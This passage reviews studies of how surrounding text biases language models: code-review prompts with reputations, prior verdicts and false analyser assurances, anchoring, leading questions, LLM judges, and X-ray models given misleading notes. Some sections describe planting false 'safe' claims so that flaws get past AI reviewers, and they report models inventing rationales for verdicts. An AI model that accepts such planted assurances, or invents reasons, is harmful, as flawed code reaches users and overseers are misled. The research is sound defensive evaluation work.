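Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested eight models and varied only the text around the code. Their main data set had 435 flawed C or C++ functions and the patched version of each. They also used 970 flawed Python functions and 1,242 flawed Java functions, without patched versions.

The prompts varied three kinds of context, using pairs of contrasting wordings. For author reputation, they attributed the code to either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. For a prior verdict, they said that an automated analysis had marked the code either safe or vulnerable. For framing, one pair stressed either the delays that false alarms cause or the damage that a missed flaw can do, and the other asked the model either to verify that the code followed security guidelines or to identify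 violations of them.

On average, the gap in detection between the reassuring and alarming versions was 33.2 percent for framing, 23.5 percent for a prior verdict and 18.4 percent for author reputation. These figures are percentages of each model's detection rate with a neutral prompt. Llama 3.3, for example, detected 52.2 percent of the C and C++ flaws with a neutral prompt, 28.3 percent after a "safe" verdict and 69.2 percent after a "vulnerable" one, a gap of 41 points, or 78 percent of its neutral rate. The averages ignore the direction of the gap, so a model that did the opposite of what the context suggested still counts as susceptible.

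Framing had the largest effect. On average, the prompt about delays cut detection by 25 points compared with the neutral prompt, whereas the prompt about damage hardly changed it. But the effect of framing is also the easiest to defend. A reviewer can infer something about what its employer wants from a prompt that stresses the problems that false alarms cause, and if it then demands more evidence, it may be doing its job. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance and identifying violations are different tasks. A prior verdict is closer to the officer's "hostile", because it is a claim about the case.

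Applying the two formulas to the published rates for an explicit prior verdict on C and C++ code gives these results for three of the models:

| Model | Prior verdict in the prompt | Flawed functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | None | 52.2% | 49.4% | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 | Safe | 28.3% | 23.0% | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 | Vulnerable | 69.2% | 67.6% | 0.05 | −0.48 |
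| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 73.1% | 63.5% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Safe | 61.2% | 51.3% | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Vulnerable | 89.2% | 83.7% | 0.26 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 90.1% | 86.0% | 0.21 | −1.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | Safe | 90.3% | 88.5% | 0.10 | −1.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | Vulnerable | 81.1% | 77.7% | 0.12 | −0.82 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's threshold moved in the direction of each verdict and its d′ barely changed, so the effect was almost entirely a change of threshold. GPT-5.2 instead flagged less code after a "vulnerable" verdict. With 435 functions of each kind, differences of about 0.1 in d′ could be due to chance.

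The same pattern appeared across the whole experiment. Shahriar and colleagues plotted the change in false alarms against the change in detections for all 48 combinations of model and context. The fitted line had a slope of 0.994, so each extra point of detection came with about one extra point of false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged functions that were flawed, mostly stayed between 49 and 55 percent.

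These results provide only limited evidence about discrimination. Half of the functions were flawed, so a reviewer flagging them at random would also reach a precision of 50 percent. Models with a d′ between 0 and 0.3 have almost no discrimination to lose, so a briefing that would greatly reduce a good reviewer's discrimination might have no measurable effect on theirs. The test was also narrow, because it used functions taken out of their programs and limited each explanation to ten words. Claude Opus 4.6, working with Mozilla, found 22 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, so low scores on isolated functions do not show what models can do with a whole program.

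These shifts are not necessarily bias. Shahriar and colleagues give two reasons for thinking they are: an alarming context that only made a model look more closely should help it find more flaws without raising more false alarms, and a reassuring context does not remove a flaw from the code. But a reviewer that properly raised its estimate of the chance of a flaw would flag more sound code as well as more flawed code, and one that followed a usually reliable "safe" verdict would miss some flaws. As with the officer's briefing, the right weight depends on the source's record, and the experiment did not give the models a scanner with a known record.

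The explanations are better evidence of misreading. When the prompt attributed the code to a security engineer, GPT-5.2 became more suspicious and correctly flagged nine flawed functions that it had cleared under both the neutral prompt and the junior developer's name. Only two of the nine explanations identified the flaw, two were partly right and five were wrong. In one function, duplicate names in a file could crash the program, but GPT-5.2 instead reported that a pointer to a loop variable might become invalid, a problem that did not exist. Nine cases are too few to establish how often this happens, and the model may have settled on the verdict first and made up a reason afterwards.

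The context mattered more where the code was harder to judge. Shahriar and colleagues sorted the 14 most common types of flaw into those recognisable from a familiar pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice, and those that require reasoning about the program's state, such as a possible division by zero. A prior verdict moved detection by an average of 16.8 points for flaws that require reasoning and 10.5 for familiar patterns. Author reputation moved it by 17.0 and 8.6 points, respectively. A shift in threshold should have this effect, since ambiguous cases lie closest to the threshold.

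Mitropoulos and colleagues found that flaws involving injected commands were more susceptible than memory errors. This result does not fit this division neatly, because injected commands often leave recognisable patterns too. Both teams also showed that people who submit code can deliberately exploit these effects to get flaws past a review.

### Models check alarms more often than reassurances

A prior verdict of "safe" gives a reviewer nothing specific to check. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested specific claims, which a model could check against the code. They wrote a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, to produce notes about C and C++ functions. The analyser might report that a certain line checks an index before the function uses it, or that no such check exists.

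The full study used 916 pairs of flawed and patched functions and 11 model configurations from four vendors. For the main comparison, Liu and Gao gave models true notes about the operations that the developers' fix had affected, and then false notes about the same operations. The false note was an assurance that the missing check was present in a flawed function, or an alarm that the new check was missing from a patched one. Anyone could refute either claim by reading the function. For instance, one assurance cited a check on line 12, which only returned an error.

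They then measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P("safe" | false assurance) − P("safe" | true notes)

alarm shift = P("vulnerable" | false alarm) − P("vulnerable" | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

If false notes only moved the threshold up or down by similar amounts, both shifts would be positive and the asymmetry would be close to zero. In seven models that Liu and Gao had not used to develop the measure, the average asymmetry was +0.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. False assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points *away* from "vulnerable".

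The models differed in how much code they flagged to begin with, and a model that already flags nearly everything cannot flag much more after a false alarm. This limit could reduce the alarm shift to zero, but it could not make the model flag less, so it does not explain why the shift was negative.

The clearest example is deepseek-chat, a DeepSeek model without extended reasoning. It detected 75 percent of 83 flawed functions with true notes and 64 percent with false assurances. On 67 patched functions, false alarms raised the share it correctly cleared from 67 to 79 percent. This may be because the model disputed the note in 80 percent of its answers to false alarms, but in only 28 percent of its answers to false assurances. When a note said that a check was missing, the model usually went to the line, found the check and rejected the note. It more often repeated as fact a note's claim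 that a check was there, then went on to something else.

Signal detection measures can hide the effects of false notes when both kinds are pooled. With true notes, the model's hit rate was 75 percent and its false-alarm rate 33 percent, which gives a d′ of 1.11 and a c of −0.12. With a false note about the disputed check on every function, the rates were 64 and 21 percent, which gives a d′ of 1.16 and a c of 0.22. The harm from false assurances and the benefit from false warnings happened to cancel out in d′, so the model seems only to have become more cautious. Liu and Gao had to analyze the two kinds of false note separately to see that the assurances were misleading the model while the warnings were prompting it to look.

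Accepting a false assurance is a misreading in the same sense as in the radar track case, because the model describes the code as containing a check that is not there. But the model seems able to read the code. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim in a separate call, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms, and wrongly rejected only 2 percent of the true assurances. However, it also rejected 45 percent of the true warnings, so its refutations of false alarms partly reflected a general tendency to reject warnings.

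One objection is that assurances may be harder to refute than alarms. A model can refute an alarm by finding one check, but to refute an assurance it has to establish that there is no check anywhere relevant. The verification calls, run on a single model, only partly answer this objection. On 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false claim in 48 patched versions but in only 36 flawed ones. Liu and Gao conclude that the asymmetry comes mainly from whether the model checks a claim, but that their design cannot fully separate this from how hard the claim is to check.

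The asymmetry was positive in six of the seven new models, and false assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points. Kimi K2.6 flagged nearly everything, and neither kind of false note had much effect on it. Alibaba's qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms. False assurances at first seemed not to affect its detection, but on a new set of functions they cut it from 89 to 78 percent. For deepseek-chat, the drop on that new set was only 6 points and could have been chance. Across all the sets each model had run on, detection fell by 8 points for both qwen-plus and deepseek-chat.

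Liu and Gao fixed their hypothesis and analysis before running the seven new models, but did not publish that plan until afterwards. The notes came from their own analyser, and the functions in the main comparison had at most 150 lines. Real tools may make errors that are harder to spot. The direction of the asymmetry may also depend on the task, since it has been reversed in agents that grade finished work.

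For an engineer, the practical risk is that an analyser's guarantees may be false. Giving two DeepSeek models every true note the analyser produced did little to offset this risk, raising their accuracy by only 2 points, which could have been chance. Having a model verify each claim in a separate step protected better against false guarantees than warning it in the prompt.

The reputation experiment by Shahriar and colleagues provides some evidence for this asymmetry. For the two Llama models, Mistral and DeepSeek, the security engineer's name lowered detection by 7 to 17 points compared with the neutral prompt, while the junior developer's name raised it by at most 7 points. But when the prompt described the author's record on software performance instead of security, the alarming description generally had the larger effect. Neither description contained a claim that the model could check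 against the code, so the experiment did not test whether it would do so.

### Misleading comments in the code

False reassurance does not always make models miss flaws in code. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short samples in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one flaw. Eight models reviewed each sample once without comments and once with comments falsely claiming that a security team had already approved the code. The comments had no statistically significant effect on any model. The detection rate went from 95.0 to 94.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, from 93.0 to 91.9 percent for GPT-5.2, and from 53 to 58 percent for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the weakest model. Thornton also tried more elaborate false claims on 30 of the samples, and they were no more effective.

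Individual verdicts can change even when the average does not. Llama 3.3 detected 72 flaws without the comments and 71 with them, but the comments run missed 12 flaws that the other run had found (harmful flips) and found 11 that it had missed (helpful flips). Thornton ran each combination only once, so some of these flips would probably have happened by chance without any comments. So many flips would also make an effect of a few points hard to detect.

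All 100 samples contained a flaw, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. Without clean samples, there is no false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′ or c. If a model flags nearly everything, its threshold can shift somewhat without changing its detection rate. A program scored each answer by looking for keywords associated with the flaw. This made vague alarms less likely to count as detections, but it could not show how often the model would flag clean code.

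Three of the models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, also appear in the study by Shahriar and colleagues, and comparing their results helps to explain why the two studies differ. Detection by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed little in either study when the text called the code safe. Llama 3.3's detection fell by one point in Thornton's test, but by 24 points in the Shahriar study when a prompt said that an automated analysis had marked the code safe. Thornton put the reassurance in the comments, where a reviewer might expect the programmer's own claims, whereas Shahriar and colleagues put it in the request itself, which a model has more reason to trust.

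The code was also different. Thornton's samples were typically 15 to 60 lines, and he used conventional static analysers to confirm that each flaw was detectable. Llama 3.3 found 72 percent of those flaws when the code had no comments, against 52 percent of the flaws from real projects, where it did little better than guessing. A false claim of safety has less influence on a reviewer who can plainly see the flaw. Neither study put the same reassurance in both places for the same code, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the claim's source from the effect of the code's difficulty.

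## Anchoring and framing: effects of numbers and wording

A comment claiming that a security team has approved some code is about the code, and a reviewer might have reason to believe it. But language models also change their answers because of context that carries no information about the case. In anchoring, an estimate moves towards a number the person or system has already seen. In framing, the answer differs between two wordings that mean the same thing.

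The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstrations of anchoring and framing. They spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. In a later experiment, people were much more likely to choose a policy when it was described as saving 200 of 600 lives than when it was described as letting 400 people die.

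Suppose a system correctly puts the chance that the radar contact is an attacker at 60 percent, and the request form has a random serial number. The number is equally likely to be 90 whether the contact is an attacker or an airliner, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 60 percent. If the system answers 70 percent on form 90 and 50 percent on form 10, the serial number has anchored it and both answers are wrong. To test for framing, an experimenter could ask how likely the contact is to be civilian. The answer should be 40 percent, and an answer of 50 percent would be inconsistent with the system's first estimate.

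Anchoring and framing effects are easier to establish as errors than the effect of a briefing, because a briefing may be informative, in which case a system is right to move towards it. This requires that the number be arbitrary and the two wordings equivalent, and many experiments on language models meet these conditions only in part. They also tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the figures they report are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

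### Arbitrary and plausible anchors

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions drafted by DeepSeek-R1 and checked by people. In 60 of the questions, the model had to say whether a quantity was higher or lower than a given number, the anchor, and then estimate the quantity. For the water used each year to grow the world's avocados, the anchors were 3.65 and 10.85 billion cubic metres, and the correct answer was 6.9 billion. The other 40 questions each followed an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican.

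For the higher-or-lower questions, the researchers usually ran each anchor 100 times and calculated an index:

anchoring index = |median after high anchor − median after low anchor| ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

If a model's median estimate for the avocados were 5 after the low anchor and 8.6 after the high one, the index would be 3.6 ÷ 7.2, or 0.5. A model that ignored the anchors would score 0, and people typically score between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question as showing anchoring if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. For the irrelevant numbers, they compared answers with and without the number and required both a significant shift and an average difference of more than 20 percent.

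| Model | Higher-or-lower questions showing anchoring | Irrelevant-number questions showing anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 33.3% | 5.0% |

Irrelevant numbers had much less effect on the stronger models. The 5 percent for Qwen3 is just two questions. But the numbers in the higher-or-lower questions shifted even the strongest models' answers about a third of the time.

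Moving towards these anchors may not be an error. They lay between half and twice the true value, and the researchers had chosen questions whose answers the models were unlikely to know. A model that doesn't know the answer would often get closer to the truth by moving towards such an anchor, and people who ask whether something is more than 3.65 seldom pick the number at random. The irrelevant numbers are a better test of anchoring as an error, but still a rough one, because the 20 percent criterion would also count an answer that moved away from 114.

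### Measuring the shift in a model's probabilities

If a model's output probabilities are available, an experimenter can measure an anchor's effect without collecting hundreds of answers. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, did this with Llama-2-7B and five smaller models: Gemma-2B, Phi-2, Falcon-RW-1B, GPT-Neo and GPT-2. All six are old enough that the results are mainly of historical interest, but the method still works on any model that exposes its probabilities:

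1. Build a prompt from four parts: a scene ("The spinner stopped at"), the anchor, a higher-or-lower question and a request for an estimate.
2. Compute the probability that the model would continue with each of the 101 answers from "0%" to "100%".
3. Rescale these probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Multiply each answer by its probability and add up the results, which gives the model's expected answer.
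5. Repeat with a different anchor and subtract.

On a question about the share of South American countries in the United Nations, Gemma-2B's expected answer was 23.4 percent after an anchor of 10 and 52.1 percent after an anchor of 65. Across the six models and ten pairs of anchored prompts, the expected answer was higher after the higher anchor in 58 of 60 comparisons. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across models was about 7 points, compared with 20 in the wheel-of-fortune experiment.

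Some of the apparent anchoring may be copying. Llama-2's expected answer to a question about the share of European Union members was 64.3 after an anchor of 65 and 84.2 after an anchor of 85. A model that repeated the anchor instead of estimating would produce the same pattern.

Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability, compared with the other parts of the prompt. The other three parts can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. For each combination, Valencia-Clavijo computed how much adding the anchor changed the logarithm of the answer's probability, and then took the average. This is called a Banzhaf value, after a method for measuring the power of voters:

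anchor's contribution to answer i = average over 8 combinations of [log P(i | parts with anchor) − log P(i | same parts without anchor)]

The last step averaged the contributions over all 101 answers and compared the two anchors. For Gemma-2B and the South American question, the high anchor's contribution was 2.45 greater, equivalent to multiplying probabilities by 11.5. But for GPT-Neo, the high anchor contributed less than the low one in eight of ten comparisons, even though the expected answer rose every time.

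The two results are compatible. An average over all 101 answers shows whether the anchor makes percentages in general more probable, but not whether it favours high percentages over low ones. For a briefing, a more useful measure would be the briefing's contribution to "hostile" minus its contribution to "civilian", which is the shift in the log odds between the two verdicts.

### Where in the model an anchor acts

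Probabilities show how far an anchor moved the answer, but not where in the model this happened. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or piece of a word, using the hidden states of other words. Huang and colleagues studied these states in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, using ten questions that had already produced anchoring.

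Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs. In the clean run, the model reads the whole prompt and the researchers save its hidden states. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the words they are interested in, including the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower", which changes the model's prediction. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved hidden state, for one word at one layer. If this brings the prediction closer to the clean one, that state carried information the model was using:

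recovery = D(clean ‖ corrupted) − D(clean ‖ restored)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A recovery of zero means putting the state back did not help.

For the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower", recovery was noticeable only before the middle layers. Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly in the model's early layers, but the evidence is thin. By the middle layers, the model may have passed the anchor's information on to the hidden states of other words, so restoring the anchor's own state would no longer help. The same would be true of any word the model had finished processing, whether or not it distorted the answer. The early layers may therefore be where the model processes the number, while the estimate goes wrong later. The anchor also mattered no more than the words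 naming the subject of the question, and the ten questions included none without anchoring for comparison. The result therefore doesn't show that a briefing such as "hostile" acts in the early layers.

### Asking the opposite question

A system that answers "yes" to both "Is this contact hostile?" and "Is this contact non-hostile?" has contradicted itself, whatever the contact is. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 14 models acting as judges, that is, grading or classifying text. They judged whether answers were truthful, whether comments were toxic, whether sentences were grammatical, and whether a chatbot's response gave practical help towards something prohibited. Each question had a positive form ("Is this response toxic?") and a negative one ("Is this response non-toxic?"), with 1,000 cases for each of the first three tasks and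 300 for the last.

GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 contradicted themselves least, in just under 6 percent of cases on average. GPT-4o did so in 7.6 percent, and the smallest Llama in 66 percent, more than the 50 percent expected from flipping a coin. Larger models were generally more consistent, but on toxic comments the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 contradicted itself in 71 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for the version half its size.

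Hwang and colleagues turned off random word choice in the models where they could. The other models can contradict themselves by chance, so some of their inconsistency may not come from the wording. Small models may also misunderstand negation.

Compared with the average judge, the Llama models leaned towards "yes" and the GPT models towards "no". The direction matters when testing a briefing because, if an experimenter only ever asks "Is the contact hostile?", a general tendency to answer "yes" looks like a low threshold for hostility. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that asking the reversed question as well cannot show whether the model favours the verdict, the word "yes" or its printed position, because the three coincide in such questions.

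### Leading questions and requests for support

A question can also suggest an answer. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 54,000 variants of questions about 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and household robotics. For law, medicine and finance, they tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi families. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

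In one legal case, someone asked how to file a small claim against a chain whose local shop had closed. The right category was "courts", but a leading question might ask whether this was a consumer question. Kim and colleagues also tested a misleading premise, such as the person's dissatisfaction with the shop, both alone and with a leading question. With neutral multiple-choice questions, the models chose the right answer in 55 to 62 percent of cases. The table gives the accuracy of three models when the question or premise pointed to a wrong answer.

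| Model | Leading question | Misleading premise alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 85.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.7% | 77.1% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 67.4% | 58.9% |

Leading questions greatly reduced the accuracy of the smaller models and had little effect on the largest. Misleading premises, which are more like a briefing than leading questions are, raised accuracy above the neutral level for all nine models. A truly misleading premise should not do that. Kim and colleagues describe the question accompanying the premise as neutral, but in the yes-or-no example they print, it names the correct category. If the multiple-choice questions did so too, the models may have been following that hint. The experiment therefore doesn't show that misleading premises are harmless.

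Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every yes-or-no variant of any case correctly. This is a strict test, because each case had about 63 variants. A model that was right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 right in only 4 percent of cases. The average accuracy of 52 to 61 percent is more informative, because guessing would score about 50 percent. In the robotics test, GPT-4.1 mini controlled a simulated household robot and completed an average of 56 percent of a task with a neutral instruction, 55 percent with one biased in the right direction, and 52 percent with one biased in the wrong direction.

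*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of prompt on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Both kinds stated the user's belief and asked a yes-or-no question. In the explicit kind, the user also asked the model to focus on evidence that supported the belief, or on evidence that challenged it. The prompts were balanced so that a model that ignored the user would give the suggested answer half the time.

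| Model | Followed an explicit request to support or challenge | Agreed with a belief that the user only stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 80.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6% | 51.5% |

Explicit requests moved the answers far more than stated beliefs did. But a model that answers as requested may be obeying an instruction about which side to argue, so the first column is little help in judging how it reads evidence. The models also followed requests on factual questions, which is more troubling. On the sum of a triangle's angles, they followed the request 75 percent of the time. If they always followed requests that agreed with the textbook answer, they also followed half of those that contradicted it. Some justified the contradictory answer by appealing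 to curved geometry, in which the angles need not add up to 180 degrees.

The effect of a stated belief was statistically significant only for Qwen 2.5 and GPT-5 Nano. In their discussion, Adas and colleagues also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 as affected, but their test does not support this. They may have missed an effect in Gemini 3 Pro, which declined to pick a side in 7.6 percent of answers. Among its definite answers, 54 percent agreed with the user, nearly as high a share as for GPT-5 Nano.

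These small effects are compatible with the shifts that Atwell and colleagues found when they asked models for probabilities, because a user's belief might move an estimate from 70 to 80 percent without changing the model's answer from "yes".

### The same patient in different words

In practice, two accounts of a case usually differ in more than wording. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 cases from medical licensing exams in three ways each. One version kept the clinical style. In the other two, the patient described the illness in the first person, emphasizing money and work in one and family, tradition and bodily metaphor in the other. An automated check confirmed that every original fact was still there, and three physicians who read 300 of the retellings found no facts missing or altered.

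All 12 open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, were less accurate with the patients' versions than with the clinical version. Average accuracy was 63.5 percent with the clinical version, 54.6 percent with the version about money and work, and 53.1 percent with the version about family and tradition. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the gap did not shrink noticeably with size.

One patient with frontotemporal dementia said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." The clinical version read "no hallucinations". Eight of 11 models gave the correct diagnosis from the clinical version. When the wording mentioned phantoms, eight of 11 answered Lewy body dementia, which typically involves visual hallucinations. Singh and colleagues think the models read the metaphor as a symptom. If so, they clearly misread it, because the patient was denying the symptom. But Lewy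 body dementia was also the most common answer after the version about money and work, so the mention of phantoms may not fully explain the error.

The study does not isolate the effect of wording, and Singh and colleagues do not claim that it does. The patients' versions were more than twice as long, often left out the exact age and usually added medically relevant details. The model that wrote them was also run at a setting that made its output more random. Some of these differences can be ruled out as the main cause of the gap. It was almost the same, at 9.4 points, in cases where neither patient's version added more than one relevant detail. In the 84 money-and-work versions where the model had also copied in the entire original case, accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical version.

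This is weak evidence about briefings, because the retellings did not suggest any particular diagnosis. In signal detection terms, the models seem to have lost discrimination, whereas a briefing that says "pneumonia" could also shift the threshold for that diagnosis. The result does suggest that when testing a briefing, the baseline run should include a neutral text of similar length and style. Otherwise, the experimenter may mistake the effect of extra text for the effect of the briefing's claims.

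### When the anchor is an earlier verdict

The anchoring experiment most similar to a briefing gave models scores that appeared to come from an earlier review. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave its attempt number and a prior score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from below the pass mark, but did not disclose this to the models.

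Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average when they saw this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades fell by 0.71 points, which reduced its share of passes by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's grades fell by 0.41 points and its share of passes by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's grades hardly changed. Of the four kinds of text, the effect was smallest for code reviews, at 0.05 points on average, compared with 0.34 for factual answers.

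The size of the prior score did not always matter. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave a 93 percent probability to a score starting with 5 when it saw no prior score, and nearly 100 percent to one starting with 4 when it did. Prior scores of 1 and 3.9 had almost the same effect. On a summary about relativity, its grade rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score. On the creative writing piece, GPT-4.1 seems to have responded to being told that the text had failed before, which is more a briefing than an anchor. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the score from the effects of the attempt number and the other changes to the prompt.

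A second experiment used categories, which are closer to "hostile" and "civilian". GPT-4.1 sorted commercial messages into three classes of compliance, and people supplied the correct labels. For 219 messages, the researchers added a wrong label as an earlier verdict, much like the false "safe" verdicts in the security reviews. Accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. Of the 167 messages that GPT-4.1 had classified correctly without the added label, 17, or 10 percent, flipped to that wrong label. An older classifier had mislabeled another 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 22 percent of these when it was not shown the old label and 11 percent when it was.

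Every label in the experiment was wrong, so these figures measure the harm from following an earlier label but not the benefit. The older classifier had been right on about half of the 441 messages. If its errors were spread evenly over the other two classes, it would give a particular label twice as often to messages where that label was correct as to messages from either of the other classes. Even a model that had this record and weighed the label properly would follow it in close cases, and would sometimes be wrong as a result.

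## Written context against the image: chest X-rays

Radiologists usually get a briefing with a chest X-ray. The ordering doctor writes a clinical indication, a line or two about the symptoms and the suspected illness, and the patient's file may contain earlier X-rays and reports. Good practice requires radiologists to use this information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cloudy patch that could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the likely explanation is pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

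The cough changes the prior odds, as the officer's intelligence does for the radar contact, but it doesn't change what the image shows. If the lung is clear and a system reports a patch because of the note, it has misread the image. Radiologists have names for the biases this kind of context can cause. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* lists "framing bias", which comes from the referral, and "satisfaction of report", which comes from someone's earlier reading.

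### A misleading note beside the X-ray

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) tests whether vision-language models keep a correct reading of an X-ray when also given misleading context. It uses 240 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a research archive of X-rays and reports. For each case, a radiologist confirmed the finding on the image, such as fluid around the lung, and chose a plausible but wrong finding that the original report did not list alongside it.

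The models received each X-ray alone and then with five kinds of context, each in a reliable and a misleading version. Three were texts: the clinical indication, a report on an earlier X-ray, and a preliminary note on the current one. For the misleading versions, the radiologist rewrote the original texts to point to the wrong finding but kept details such as the side of the body and the severity. The fourth was an earlier X-ray, and its misleading version came from another patient who had the wrong finding. The fifth was an arrow drawn on the current image, pointing either at the real finding or away from it. Only some cases had arrows, so there were 2,522 instances in total.

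Ten models had to choose one of 12 answers, including "no finding". Lee and colleagues then calculated two measures from the cases that each model had got right with the image alone:

switch-to-wrong rate = cases right alone but wrong with the context ÷ cases right alone

context-aligned error rate = switches to the finding that the context implied ÷ all switches to a wrong answer

The first is a rate of harmful flips, and the second shows whether the flips matched what the briefing suggested. The table gives averages across the ten models.

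| Context | Switched to wrong, reliable version | Switched to wrong, misleading version | Misleading switches that matched the implied finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Clinical indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Across all models, 74.6 percent of answer switches under misleading text were to the implied finding, compared with 17.6 percent under misleading images. If switches were spread evenly over the 11 wrong answers, about 9 percent would match the implied finding.

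A misleading indication flipped 46 percent of correct answers, but the column for reliable context shows that a genuine one flipped 31 percent, so the misleading content accounts for perhaps 14 points. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the genuine indications and earlier reports may not have fitted the current finding well. The difference is much larger for the preliminary note, at 65 points, partly because its reliable version came from the radiologist's report on the same image and largely revealed the answer.

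Many of the "correct" answers were also lucky guesses. With the image alone, accuracy ranged from 8.3 percent for Llama 3.2 to 35.8 percent for NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a model specialised in chest X-rays. Random guessing among 12 answers would get 20 of the 240 cases right on average, and Llama 3.2 got 20. Any change to the prompt can easily turn a lucky guess into a wrong answer, which inflates the switch rate. But luck doesn't explain why the new answers so often matched the text. Among models with an image-only accuracy of at least 20 percent, the gap between text and images was 55.9 points, almost the same as the 57.0 points for all ten models.

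GPT-5.5 often switched answers even after allowing for lucky guesses. It was right on 73 cases with the image alone. If it either recognised the finding or guessed evenly among the 12 answers, about 15 of those were lucky guesses. In a later run, the misleading preliminary note flipped its answer on 56 of the 73. Even if those 56 included all 15 lucky guesses, the note also flipped 41 of the other 58, or 71 percent. However, even the most accurate model in the test was wrong on almost two-thirds of the images, so the experiment can't show how a model that reads X-rays well would respond.

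Following the note may be sensible for models that read X-rays this poorly. Their average accuracy was 24 percent with the image alone, 66 percent with a reliable preliminary note and 9 percent with a misleading one, so adding notes would improve overall accuracy if more than about a quarter of them were right. For clinical indications, the break-even point is just under half. The prompt didn't tell the models how often the notes were right, so switching answers doesn't by itself show that they weighed the evidence badly.

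The comparison between text and images is also uneven. A misleading note contains the name or a description of the wrong finding. Another patient's X-ray can mislead a model in the same direction only if the model recognises the finding in it. These models often could not recognise findings, and Lee and colleagues did not check whether they recognised the ones in the misleading X-rays. An arrow pointing at the wrong place does not specify a finding. The low figure for images may therefore reflect difficulty reading images as much as a preference for text.

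The models had to answer with a single letter, and none of the options was "uncertain", so a model that detected the conflict could not report it. The open models could not reason before answering, and Lee and colleagues ran the three commercial models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, at minimal reasoning effort. The researchers limit their conclusion to direct answers, and the experiment provides no evidence about models that reason at length.

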